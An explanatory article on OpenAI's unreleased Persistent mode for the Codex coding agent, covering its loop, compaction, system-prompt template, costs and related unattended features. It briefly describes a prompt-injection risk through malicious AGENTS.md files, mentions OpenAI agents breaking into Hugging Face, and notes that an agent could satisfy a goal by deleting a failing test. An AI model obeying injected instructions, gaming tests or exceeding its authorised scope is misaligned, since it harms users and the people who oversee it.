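# OpenAI's Persistent Mode for the Codex Coding Agent

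## Codex and how a coding agent normally finishes its work

Persistent mode is an unreleased setting for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that would keep the agent working until the user puts it to sleep. WIRED reported on the code for it in August 2026. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relayed the article, the agent would also set its own follow-up tasks and could message the user without being asked. *OpenAI quiere un Codex que no para nunca* (2026), from the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that OpenAI confirmed an internal test but had no plans for an immediate launch.

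An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. Today's Codex eventually leaves that loop and hands control back to the user. Persistent mode would change when that happens.

### The Codex products

OpenAI offers several products under the Codex name. The oldest, Codex CLI, runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. OpenAI launched it in April 2025 and a web version in May. By September, programmers could also use Codex from their code editor or phone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). OpenAI released a Mac desktop app in February 2026, and in July, 9to5Mac reports, Codex "effectively became" the new ChatGPT desktop app. The same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as analysing a budget or preparing a sales meeting.

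OpenAI develops the terminal version in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can read its source code there, including code for features OpenAI has not announced. Features in the terminal version tend to reach the other products later, according to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, which also relayed WIRED's findings. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains that one program, the "harness", supplies the loop for all the products.

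By June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Inside OpenAI it had almost replaced ChatGPT. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens, against 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individual users. (A token is the unit of text in which OpenAI measures and prices model use, about three quarters of an English word.)

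### A failing test, step by step

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness runs on the user's machine and carries out the actions specified in that text.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a bug in which a settings screen sometimes shows "Saved" after a click but loses the change when the page reloads. Suppose one of the project's automated tests fails because of this bug, and the user asks Codex to find the cause and fix it.

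1. The harness assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. The user's request comes last. Before it come general instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands, another keeps a plan), a description of what the agent may change, and the name of the current folder.
2. The model returns a request to use a tool, for instance a command that prints the file behind the settings screen. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt.
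3. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model. This time the model requests a run of the failing test, and the error message comes back by the same route.
4. The model requests an edit to the file and then another run of the test. If the test still fails, the new error message goes into the prompt and the model tries again.
5. After the test passes, the model returns a message for the user in place of a tool request. It describes the cause, the change and the test result. The harness displays the message and puts the cursor back in the input box.

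Then the agent waits, and nothing more happens until the user writes again.

Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the agent's reply a turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session, which OpenAI also calls a thread, consists of one or more turns and keeps their history. If the user replies that a fix broke something else, the next prompt contains the whole earlier exchange as well as the new message.

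The harness ends a turn when the model sends a message without requesting another tool call. The loop itself doesn't check whether the bug is fixed, so a turn ends the same way whether the model has solved the problem or given up halfway. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to state in the request what must be true before the task counts as done.

### Context windows and compaction

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the full history every time. If each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*th call carries about *nk* tokens, and all *n* calls together carry about *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A conversation of 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, is 100,000 tokens long but requires sending about 5 million. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so OpenAI's servers can cache the earlier computation and process only what is new. The computation then grows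 in proportion to the length of the session, though changing the model or tools partway through can force the servers to redo the earlier work.

The model's context window also sets a hard limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to the specifications in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is close to 800,000 English words, but an agent that reads many files and prints long test logs can still fill it.

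Codex deals with this through compaction. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. In early versions the user had to type a command to start compaction. Codex now does it automatically and can do so repeatedly within one session.

Compaction loses information. In the launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that each round can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. To address this, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and keeps the earlier windows searchable. It introduced this as an experimental option in Codex and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The problem hardly arises in a ten-minute bug fix but is more serious for an agent with no planned end, because the longer it runs, the more it depends on summaries, notes and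 searches for what the user originally wanted.

### Reasoning effort

A model can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or requests a tool. This reasoning uses tokens and takes time, and the reasoning-effort setting controls how much of it the model does. The table combines advice from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and the Codex manual.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| None | The fastest replies, without a reasoning stage |
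| Low | A little reasoning, for quick and well-defined tasks |
| Medium | A balance of speed and quality; the usual starting point |
| High | More reasoning, for complex changes and debugging |
| Extra High | Longer reasoning still, for long tasks with many steps |
| Max | The most exploration and checking, for the hardest problems, where quality matters more than time or cost |

The choice depends partly on the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has no "none" level, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Codex has also had an "ultra" mode. Daniel Vaughan's *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026) explains that ultra has several agents work in parallel on parts of the task, while max deepens the reasoning of a single agent.

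More effort often makes a run longer, but at each of these levels the agent still stops when the model sends a final message. Slashdot reports that persistent mode appears in the same menu, so a setting that removes the usual stopping point would be listed among settings that mostly control depth of thought.

### Why a run ends

A run usually ends because the model treats the task as done. The accuracy of that judgement varies by model and request. According to Gizmodo, users complain that Codex stops before it has finished. OpenAI says Astra may do nearly the opposite in coding work, running broader tests than a small change needs before treating the task as complete.

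The agent may also end a turn with a question. OpenAI warns developers that Astra is more likely than earlier models to do this, so it sometimes stops where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. In Codex, Astra can also ask the user a question while continuing work that does not depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. Developers who want fewer pauses can change this behavior without retraining the model by adding a paragraph from OpenAI to its instructions, with the direction to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete".

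Some of the agent's questions are requests for permission. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* distinguishes two settings that govern these requests. The sandbox sets technical limits on which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask before it acts.

A subscription plan's usage cap can also end or interrupt a run. The manual describes the $20-a-month plan as enough for a few focused coding sessions a week, and the more expensive Pro plan allows 5 or 20 times as much usage. Since the launch of Astra, safety checks can also pause a Codex task until the user reviews the flagged action.

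It is unclear whether time alone stops a run. Slashdot, quoting WIRED, reports that the available modes stop after a few minutes or hours even if the task is incomplete. OpenAI writes in its manual that the loop ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it, and mentions no time limit. Both accounts can be true if many of the early stops happen because the model sends its final message too soon. Given how the loop works, that seems likelier than a time limit, but neither account confirms it.

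Finally, the user can interrupt the agent, which used to be the main way to correct it when it had gone in the wrong direction. GPT-6 models can also accept corrections while they work, a feature OpenAI calls mid-turn steering, so users no longer have to stop a run just to change the requirements.

### How long runs have become

In 2025 Ars Technica tested the agent mode of OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, and found that automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. Coding agents could already work much longer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for programming, had worked for more than seven hours at a time on large tasks during testing, fixing test failures until it had a working result. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could compact its own session as it neared the limit of its context window. OpenAI said this model had worked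 on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model built for long-running tasks*.

Those figures are the company's own observations of its longest runs. It did not report the number of attempts or the share that failed, so the figures show what was possible but are a poor guide to a typical run. Most runs were far shorter, and GPT-5-Codex widened the gap between short and long ones. It used 93.7% fewer tokens than the general-purpose GPT-5 on the tenth of employee requests that needed the least output, and spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the tenth that needed the most.

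By July 2026, OpenAI was selling long agent runs to people who do not program. It promised that ChatGPT Work could stay with a project "for hours if needed", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

OpenAI's usage data measure total agent time and task size, not the length of individual runs. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile reached 71 hours, according to Antoine Buteau's summary of OpenAI's research. The 71 hours is the combined time of agents running in parallel, equivalent to an average of about three running around the clock. OpenAI also measures task size by how long the work would take a person. It estimates that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than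 an hour. The share requesting more than eight hours of human work grew fastest, from a low base. An agent may need much less time than a person for the same job, so these estimates don't show how long the agent runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a time per task for GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate ordinary computer software, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations and scored 72.6%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The better model's runs were shorter because it finished the same work sooner.

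## Persistent mode as it appears in the Codex source code

Programmers change Codex through pull requests, which are proposed edits that colleagues can review before they are merged into the program. Slashdot and Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros*, link WIRED's findings to pull request 40799 in OpenAI's public repository. OpenAI merged the central piece in late August 2026, according to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), an independent analysis. WIRED's article appeared on 27 August, one day after the technical report on how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

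That central piece is a template, written in plain English, for the system prompt, which is the set of general instructions that the model reads before the user's request. Much of what outsiders know about Persistent mode therefore comes from these instructions. They describe in some detail what OpenAI wanted the agent to do, but they don't show how well a model does it.

### The menu entry

A user would switch the mode on in the reasoning-effort menu, where it appears beside low, medium and max with the description "Continue working until put to sleep". *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* takes this placement as a sign that OpenAI regards persistence as a way to use computing power rather than as a separate feature. OpenAI may also have chosen the menu for convenience, because Codex already sends the chosen effort level to OpenAI's servers and another level probably needs less new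 code than a new kind of setting. If users can still pick only one level at a time, someone who selects Persistent mode cannot also select low or max, and it is unclear how deeply the model would then reason at each step.

In early September the entry did not yet work. The program on the user's machine recognised the setting, but its requests to OpenAI's servers marked the level as disabled.

### Follow-up tasks

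The proactivity instructions apply when the model has finished the task and sent its answer, and the harness then "samples" it again (prompts it to generate another response) without a new message from the user. This does not happen in ordinary Codex use. When it happens in persistent mode, the agent should look for useful follow-up work.

The passage, which Miranda quotes in Spanish translation, requires follow-ups to support the finished work directly. The agent should prefer to resolve a known outstanding issue, establish an expected result or check that a change has taken effect, and should not invent unrelated work.

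That is a narrower job than the phrase "creates its own tasks" suggests. After fixing the settings bug from the previous section, the agent would have good reason to reload the page and confirm that the change is still there, but not to redesign the screen. Many cases are less clear. The agent might find the same mistake in a second settings screen, or notice that the existing test would miss a slightly different bug. The instructions leave the model to judge whether a repair there still supports the original fix. Gizmodo similarly says that the feature's usefulness depends heavily on how well the agent predicts what should come next.

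*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, an article on Daniel Vaughan's site about Codex, reports that in Codex 0.150.1, the stable version at the time, a person or a custom script had to create each follow-up task. Persistent mode would let the model decide whether to create one.

The model would be idle much of the time, although headlines described the mode as always on. The template sets checks one to three minutes apart while something is actively under way, and further apart when progress is slow. If another program can signal that it has finished, the agent should wait for that signal instead of checking repeatedly. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* found no permanently running background program or dedicated virtual machine, only the familiar loop starting repeatedly.

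"Sleep" can therefore mean that the agent is pausing between checks until a time it has chosen, or that the user has put it to sleep, in which case the work is supposed to stop.

The same analysis sorts background agents by who decides when the next step happens and who decides what that step is. In Persistent mode, the model decides both. In the scheduled and looping features OpenAI has already released for Codex, the user makes at least one of these decisions.

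### Carrying work from one session to another

According to Slashdot, the agent would create follow-up tasks across sessions, not just in the conversation where the user made the request. When it returns to a job after hours of other work, compaction may have left it with only a summary of what it was doing.

Under the template, the agent writes a short record before each sleep, listing the goal, the recent status, the conditions for counting the work as complete, and the time of the next check. The agent can then use this record to resume the job even after its earlier context is gone.

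The list does not include what the user has permitted. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* recommends the four-item record to people who run their own agents, and adds the scope of authorisation as a fifth item. This seems sensible for Codex too. If a user starts by writing, "You may edit the settings screen, but don't touch the database," and the session summary omits the database restriction, a record of the goal and the status won't restore it. OpenAI's newer tools for keeping notes and searching earlier context might, if the agent uses them.

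How a task would carry over between sessions is less certain. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* outlines a design in which the agent copies a session for each follow-up and returns results with `codex queue`, a command that sends a message from one session to another. Both features exist, but their link to Persistent mode is the article's inference. A simpler design, in which the agent reads its own notes the next time the harness calls it, would fit the template equally well.

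### Past interactions and "knowledge of the user"

The agent would use earlier conversations and what it knows about the user to decide what to do next. According to the passage that Miranda quotes, the agent may use this knowledge to rank possible follow-ups, but not to infer that the user has authorised something new.

If a user has asked for a line in the project's change log after each of the last ten bug fixes, the agent could reasonably put that line at the top of its list after the eleventh. But if the same user once allowed Codex to install a new version on the company's live website, that permission should not carry over to the new fix. A model could easily confuse "this user usually wants X" with "this user has approved X", because both are based on the same past conversations.

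The agent would also learn about a project from `AGENTS.md`, a file in which programmers leave instructions for coding agents. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* warns that someone could publish a project whose `AGENTS.md` contains harmful instructions, and that an agent that chooses its own work might adopt them as follow-up tasks. Since version 0.150.0, Codex ignores these files in projects that the user has not marked as trusted.

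### Messages to the user

Ordinary Codex mostly reports to the user by ending its turn. Persistent mode adds a tool that lets the agent message the user without being asked, so it can report a result and continue working.

The instructions tell the agent to use the tool "sparingly". One paragraph of the template covers duplicate messages, and a scheduled wake-up alone is not a reason to send a message. An agent that checks a test every two minutes could otherwise send 240 updates in eight hours, nearly all reporting that nothing had changed.

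The drawback of sending fewer messages is that the user knows less about what the agent has been doing, and the agent itself chooses what to report. A user who wants a fuller picture would have to read the session's history, which could run to hundreds of steps after a long night.

### The stated limits

The template addresses permissions in one sentence: "Persistence does not broaden that scope." An agent that may edit only one folder in an ordinary session may still edit only that folder in Persistent mode. Without existing permission, it has to stop and ask before changing anything outside the user's own system.

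For a programmer, the user's own system is roughly the computer Codex runs on. Codex stays inside that boundary when it edits a file or runs a test there, but crosses it when it uploads code to a shared repository, comments on a colleague's work or changes a live website.

The rule about outside systems does not protect against mistakes on the user's own machine. If an agent rewrites the second settings screen without being asked, it changes nothing external, so only the general sentence about scope applies. To follow that sentence, the model has to work out what the original request covered.

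*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* concludes that the mode would not change the sandbox, the approval policy or the list of folders the agent may write to, so the protection they provide would depend on how strictly the user has set them. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives an example profile that combines high reasoning effort, a separate setting, with an approval policy of "never", under which Codex does not stop to ask permission. If OpenAI allowed the same combination with Persistent mode, the agent could work all night without approval prompts. Whether it asked before making outside changes would then depend largely on the model following its instructions, which are separate from the technical limits Codex enforces.

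### Why the shared core matters

The proactivity file is in Codex's shared core, not in the terminal interface code. Miranda takes this as a hint that OpenAI could extend the feature beyond the terminal. Because the Codex products share one harness, the desktop app or the web version could use the same instructions without a rewrite. Each product would still need its own switch for the mode.

The file's location in the core is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI plans a wider release. The core contains the loop, so instructions about continuing the loop belong there even if OpenAI intends them only for the terminal. The location does show that a wider release would be easy.

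### One night with the failing test

Suppose a user selects Persistent mode at 10 p.m. and asks Codex to fix the failing test and upload the fix to the team's shared copy of the project. Servers there run the full set of tests on each new version, which programmers call continuous integration (CI). *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* presents a similar story and labels it as invented, not an OpenAI demonstration. The times and events below are also invented, and the last column separates what is in the code from what is a guess.

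| Time | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | The user selects "Continue working until put to sleep" and sends the request. | Stated: the menu entry. |
| 10:15 | Codex has found the cause, fixed it, passed the test and uploaded the fix. It sends its answer. | Ordinary Codex behavior. The speed is a guess. |
| 10:16 | The harness calls the model again, although the user has written nothing. | Stated: instructions for this case. The trigger for the call is a guess. |
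| 10:17 | The agent decides to watch the server tests, writes its four-item record and sleeps. | Stated: the record, and the preference for checking that changes took effect. The choice of task is a guess. |
| 10:19 | The tests are still running. The agent sleeps again without a message. | Stated: the interval and the restraint on messages. |
| 10:45 | Progress is slow, so the agent waits ten minutes before the next check. | Stated: longer gaps. The ten minutes are a guess. |
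| 11:30 | A server test fails because the fix does not work in an older browser. The agent corrects it and uploads a new version. | Guess. |
| 12:15 a.m. | All tests pass. The agent reports this and asks whether it should repair the same mistake in a second settings screen. | Stated: the messaging tool, and the rule against inferring new permission. The model's use of them here is a guess. |
| 12:20 to 7:00 | The harness continues to call the model, which finds nothing to do. | Guess. |
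| 7:00 | The user puts the agent to sleep. | Stated: the user can do this. |

The upload at 11:30 is the hardest step to judge because the instructions can be read as either allowing or forbidding it. The user asked for a fix and allowed Codex to upload it. A second upload seems a natural part of that request, and most programmers would be annoyed to find the work stalled until morning. But it also changes a system outside the user's own while nobody is watching, and the user's permission was for an earlier version.

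The agent's activity in the quiet hours after midnight is also uncertain because the sources differ on whether it stops by itself. The menu text implies that the agent continues until the user intervenes, but the flow chart in *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* shows it returning to wait for the user once it runs out of follow-ups. The template has an explicit rule only for monitoring. If the user has asked the agent to keep watching something, the agent may not decide by itself that the job is over. This suggests that other jobs can end, though the agent may still need an occasional call to check for new work.

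The terminal version of the harness runs on the user's machine, so a laptop that shuts down at 11 p.m. would interrupt any work due to run after that.

### What a long run would cost

OpenAI doesn't price persistent mode separately, but its developer prices, charged per million tokens, allow a rough estimate of the cost. The calculation here uses round, illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. These are not the prices of a particular model.

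The token rate depends on whether the agent is waiting for a result or working continuously, so the table lists the two cases separately. In both, compaction keeps the history at about 100,000 tokens, and the model rereads all of it at each call.

| | Waiting | Working without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | One wake-up every 2 minutes, with 2 model calls | 4 model calls a minute |
| Cached input | 200,000 tokens per wake-up | 100,000 tokens per call |
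| New input | 500 tokens per wake-up | 1,000 tokens per call |
| Output | 300 tokens per wake-up | 500 tokens per call |
| Cost of each | $0.1115 per wake-up | $0.07 per call |
| 8 hours | 240 wake-ups, about $27 | 1,920 calls, about $134 |
| 24 hours | 720 wake-ups, about $80 | 5,760 calls, about $403 |

Each wake-up of the waiting agent costs 10 cents for rereading the history, 0.25 cents for new input and 0.9 cents for output, so rereading makes up about 90% of the bill. Over eight hours, checking every minute would raise the cost to about $54, and checking every three minutes would lower it to about $18.

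The estimate depends on caching. If the servers discard the cached history before each wake-up, the first of the two calls is billed at the full price for 100,000 tokens. Eight hours of waiting then costs about $135, almost the same as eight hours of continuous work. Checking less often reduces the number of calls but may make losing the cache more likely.

Most individual users pay for Codex by subscription and would not see such a bill. At these prices, though, even the cheaper night of waiting would use more than $20 of computing, the price of the monthly plan. A subscriber would probably reach the plan's usage cap, which could interrupt the run despite the wording of the menu entry. Miranda expects OpenAI to limit the mode to specific tasks because it uses so much computing, but quotes no code that sets such a limit.

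### Why the effort menu is not a budget

Gizmodo guessed that the reasoning-effort menu was there "to avoid burning an unspeakable number of tokens overnight", and *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* called it "almost certainly a cost-control lever".

The cost of a run is the number of model calls multiplied by the average cost per call. Reasoning effort mainly affects the cost per call, by changing how many tokens the model writes while thinking. It does not limit the number of calls, and Persistent mode removes the event that usually stops them.

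Based on the figures above, a lower level would save little and wouldn't make either agent stop sooner. If it halved their output, each wake-up of the waiting agent would cost 4% less, and the agent that works without a break would cost about 11% less.

A budget needs a number and a rule for what happens when that number is reached. Codex has both in goal mode, which keeps an agent working towards a user's objective until it meets the objective or exhausts its token budget, according to *Goal Mode* (2026). Reasoning effort, by contrast, appears in OpenAI's configuration example as a word such as "high", with no amount attached. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* advises developers to set a separate limit called `rollout_budget`, which suggests that reasoning effort is not itself a budget.

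Treating the menu as a safeguard is also odd because a user can lift a limit by choosing persistent mode from it. That mode allows the agent to use more computing power, tokens and time than the others do.

### OpenAI's response and the value of unreleased code

A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was testing the feature and said there were "no immediate plans to launch it". Gizmodo asked the company separately and had no reply by the time it published.

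The confirmation shows that people at OpenAI were trying the mode out, which the code alone could not establish. It does not specify who they were, which model they used or how the agent behaved. "No immediate plans" is compatible with a launch a few months later or no launch at all. Miranda treats an eventual release as settled, but the spokesperson did not commit to one.

Software companies often merge unfinished features behind a switch, because building in small steps is easier than combining months of work at the end, and some of these features never reach customers. The merged template still shows that OpenAI had worked out the idea in practical detail, down to the number of minutes between checks, and that the design included limits on permission and messaging by August 2026. Later versions may not keep those limits, since OpenAI can rewrite a system prompt far more easily than it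 can rebuild a sandbox.

Outsiders can also see only part of the system. The public repository contains the harness, but not the OpenAI server code that determines whether the new effort level is accepted, what it costs and which safety checks run. Even with all the code, outsiders would have to run the agent to learn what "sparingly" means in practice for a given model, which might be two messages a night or twenty.

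### From September to December 2026

The first traces of Persistent mode after WIRED's report appear in version 0.151.0 of the terminal program. *0.151.0 alpha.5*, a third-party list of changes in a test build, mentions support for Persistent-mode snapshots, added "ahead of further runtime work". If the description is accurate, the parts that would run the mode were still incomplete. OpenAI released the stable version on 29 August. According to *Codex CLI v0.151.0* (2026), its main addition lets extensions inspect and rewrite the results of some tools before the model reads them.

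A month later OpenAI launched an always-on agent under another name. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the "dots" that the company presented on 29 September. These personal agents in ChatGPT keep working after the user has left, suggest or complete next steps, and ask for approval before sensitive actions. Each runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer and browser in the cloud. On 30 September OpenAI announced a new version of Codex's cloud service. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), a post on the company's developer forum, explains that tasks in the new version keep running with the user's laptop off. A sleeping laptop therefore no longer stops the work, but a cloud task can still end as usual when the agent finishes.

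Persistent mode does not appear in the Codex release notes for 29 October to 18 November (versions 0.166.0 to 0.170.0), which Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects. The most similar feature in them resumes interrupted work. On 31 October the desktop app began asking users whether to resume recent chats after a crash or restart, and by 10 November it resumed eligible chats automatically. The app can therefore restart work without a new instruction, but only interrupted work that the user had already requested.

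OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its general release notes, has no entry on the mode for 10 to 13 November either. It does announce that dots can pay for purchases after the user reviews the seller, items and total and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. These notes cover only part of the autumn, and release notes tend to omit features that users cannot yet use, so OpenAI may well have continued to develop the mode, renamed it or dropped it.

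On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask", for example by noticing that a television the user bought has become cheaper and starting a refund request once the user approves. This clearly resembles the proactivity instructions, but OpenAI has not said that dots use the Persistent-mode code. Persistent mode in the terminal would distinguish between actions on the user's own computer and actions outside it, whereas a dot runs on a machine that OpenAI provides and acts largely through the user's accounts with other services. Almost everything useful that a dot does would count as an outside action under the Codex template, which may be why OpenAI ties approval for dots to how sensitive an action is.

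## Codex features already released for unattended work

Codex users can already leave the agent working while they do something else. In March, *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (Vaughan, 2026) listed two ways to do this: scheduled automations in the desktop app, and `codex exec`, a terminal command that runs a task without a conversation. OpenAI has since added standing goals and a way to send messages to a running session. Reports in September described another mode, Watch and fix, which looks after a proposed code change.

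### Automations

An automation is a saved prompt that Codex runs on a schedule. According to *Automations*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, a standalone automation starts a new session each time, so the agent has only the prompt and the project's files to work from. A thread automation resumes an existing session, at intervals as short as a few minutes, and the agent can read the session's history. It suits jobs such as checking a slow command until it finishes. Because the history keeps growing, a thread automation that runs for weeks will probably depend on compaction, as Persistent mode would.

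For work on a project, the app must be running and the project must be on the computer's disk. Codex can edit the user's own copy or a separate one, called a worktree, which keeps its changes separate from the user's unfinished work. Results from standalone runs go to an inbox called Triage, and Codex archives runs with nothing to report.

OpenAI advises users to write thread automation prompts that will still make sense weeks later. The prompt should specify what the agent does at each wake-up, what is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for help. Persistent mode's template would supply much of this.

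When OpenAI expanded automations in April 2026, MacStories reported that Codex could also modify its own thread automations to schedule follow-ups over days or weeks. The same update let Codex remember preferences and learn from earlier actions, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). A week later, OpenAI published a tutorial, *Automations* (2026), which describes scheduled runs as making Codex "proactive". In the tutorial, the word means that the agent returns at the set time without a reminder, whereas in Persistent mode it means that the agent looks for something to do.

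A task can start in response to an event instead of at a set time. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains how users can have a task start when an email arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a proposed code change. The user describes both the event and the response in advance. Accounts on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, cannot create event-triggered tasks.

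### Standing goals

The command `/goal`, followed by an objective, keeps Codex working after a turn would normally end. According to OpenAI, the objective is both the first prompt and the test of completion, and Codex uses it to decide what to do next. OpenAI's instructions still explain how to switch the feature on, but Vaughan (2026) reports in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* that it was on by default in version 0.142.5, the stable release in July.

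OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends an objective "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog", with a command or file that can prove progress. It advises against using a goal for a loose list of unrelated work.

According to *Goal Mode*, a goal can stop when it succeeds, when its token budget runs out, when the user pauses it, or when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot remove. When the budget runs out, Codex instructs the model to wrap up. The agent itself judges whether it has succeeded, so a goal can end too early for the same reason an ordinary turn can, although a well-written goal gives the agent clearer criteria to check. Since version 0.133.0, a paused goal stays paused when the user reopens the session, which prevents an expensive run from restarting by accident.

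OpenAI tells users to treat a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor". This is reasonable when the goal is to move a project to new software while keeping every screen the same, one of OpenAI's examples, because the agent can compare the screens. It is harder to justify for another example, a "polished first version" of a game, because no test can establish that the game is polished.

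### Messages from outside a session

A user can press Tab while Codex is working to queue an instruction for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, but must have that session open. Programmers could reach a session from elsewhere only through a connection meant for other software until OpenAI added the `codex queue` command. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.148.0-alpha.22* (2026) reports that the command appeared in a test build on 18 August 2026, and Vaughan's *codex queue and Inter-Session Messaging* (2026) reports that it was in the released version 0.149.0 two days later.

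The sender identifies the session by name or by its ID, a format that Vaughan (2026), in *The `codex agents` Dashboard*, illustrates with several commands. A user who remembers an exception halfway through a long job could type:

```
codex queue --thread "dependency-updates" --message "leave the database driver alone"
```

The user can send the message without opening the session and interrupting the work. A script can send one too, so a test server could notify Codex when it has finished, and the agent would not have to keep checking. Since 29 October, the sender has been able to add `--resume` to reopen a session that is no longer loaded, according to the release notes collected by Releasebot.

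Codex can run terminal commands, so an agent in one session could in principle queue work for another session if its sandbox allowed this. The command for queuing work was built for people and scripts, but it doesn't require a person to write the message.

### Non-interactive runs and pull requests

When a programmer opens a pull request on a shared project, automated checks usually build the program from the edited code and run its tests. If a check fails, someone has to find out why before the change can safely be merged.

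`codex exec` can automate part of that work. It accepts one prompt, runs the usual loop with nobody there to answer questions, and exits. In an example from OpenAI, each failed check on GitHub starts a new job that installs Codex and runs this command. The agent reads the project, makes a small repair and reruns the tests. If the tests pass, the job opens a pull request with the repair, which OpenAI tells users to review like any other contribution.

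Some projects contain settings that could change how Codex behaves. Since version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, `codex exec` has ignored those settings in folders the user has not marked as trusted, even if the agent has permission to edit files there.

Watch and fix reportedly monitors a single pull request, checking it every ten minutes and repairing failures, and can merge the result. Its status is less certain than that of the other features because OpenAI's automations page and the Codex release notes from 29 October to 18 November do not mention it.

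OpenAI's automations page includes a suggested recurring job that "babysits" a pull request, and the public Codex repository contains a skill (a reusable set of instructions) for doing this, called *babysit-pr*. The agent is instructed to keep checking the build, the reviewers' comments and whether the change can be merged. It may retry a test up to three times if the failure seems to be due to chance, and it may fix problems that the change caused and upload the fixes. It continues until the request is merged or closed, or until it needs the user.

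The skill's summary does not list merging among the agent's actions. If Watch and fix does merge, it removes the step where a person would normally see the repair before it enters the shared code.

### One job, set up twice

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are packages of code that other people maintain. New versions fix security flaws but sometimes break the programs that use them. Developers have to install each new version, run the tests and repair what fails, which is dull and easy to postpone.

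A user could give the job to a standalone automation every Monday at 7 a.m., with a prompt like this:

```
Find outdated dependencies. Install minor updates and run all tests.
List major updates but don't install them.
If nothing is outdated, report nothing.
```

OpenAI recommends trying the prompt by hand first and reviewing the results of the first few scheduled runs. Without a trial, the Monday job could easily fail on its first run, because it has to download new packages. In the sandbox setting that lets Codex edit only the project, an automation's tool calls fail if they need the network. The user would have to write a rule that lets the download command run outside the sandbox.

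After that, the updates would wait in Triage each Monday for the user to review. Each run starts fresh, so if a minor update breaks the tests and the agent leaves it out, the next Monday's agent will find the same update and try it again. To avoid this, the user could have the agent record failed updates in a file, or use a thread automation, which keeps earlier attempts in its history.

The same job looks different as a goal:

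```
/goal Update every dependency to the newest stable version available today,
without stopping until all tests pass. Update one package at a time and log
the result. Don't delete or weaken any test.
```

This suits a project that nobody has updated for two years. The agent can spend hours on a difficult package and keeps track of what it has already tried. The word "today" keeps the objective fixed if someone publishes a new version during the run. Without the ban on weakening tests, the agent could meet the stopping condition by deleting a failing test.

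The goal ends once the tests pass, and the dependencies then start to go out of date again. A sensible user would probably run the goal once to update them and then use the automation to keep them current.

With Persistent mode, the user might write only "update the dependencies". Checking that the program still starts afterwards would clearly be a follow-up to that request. Installing versions released next week might be a follow-up or a new job, and the model would have to decide which.

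### Comparison with Persistent mode

| Feature | Who starts the work | Who writes the next task | What ends it | When the user hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone automation | A schedule | The user, in a saved prompt | Each run ends as usual; the schedule continues | When a run has findings |
| Thread automation | A schedule, which the model can change | The user, though the model can revise the prompt | A condition in the prompt, or the user | In the same session, as the prompt directs |
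| Queued message | A person or a script | Whoever sends the message | The session finishes its turn | In the session that receives it |
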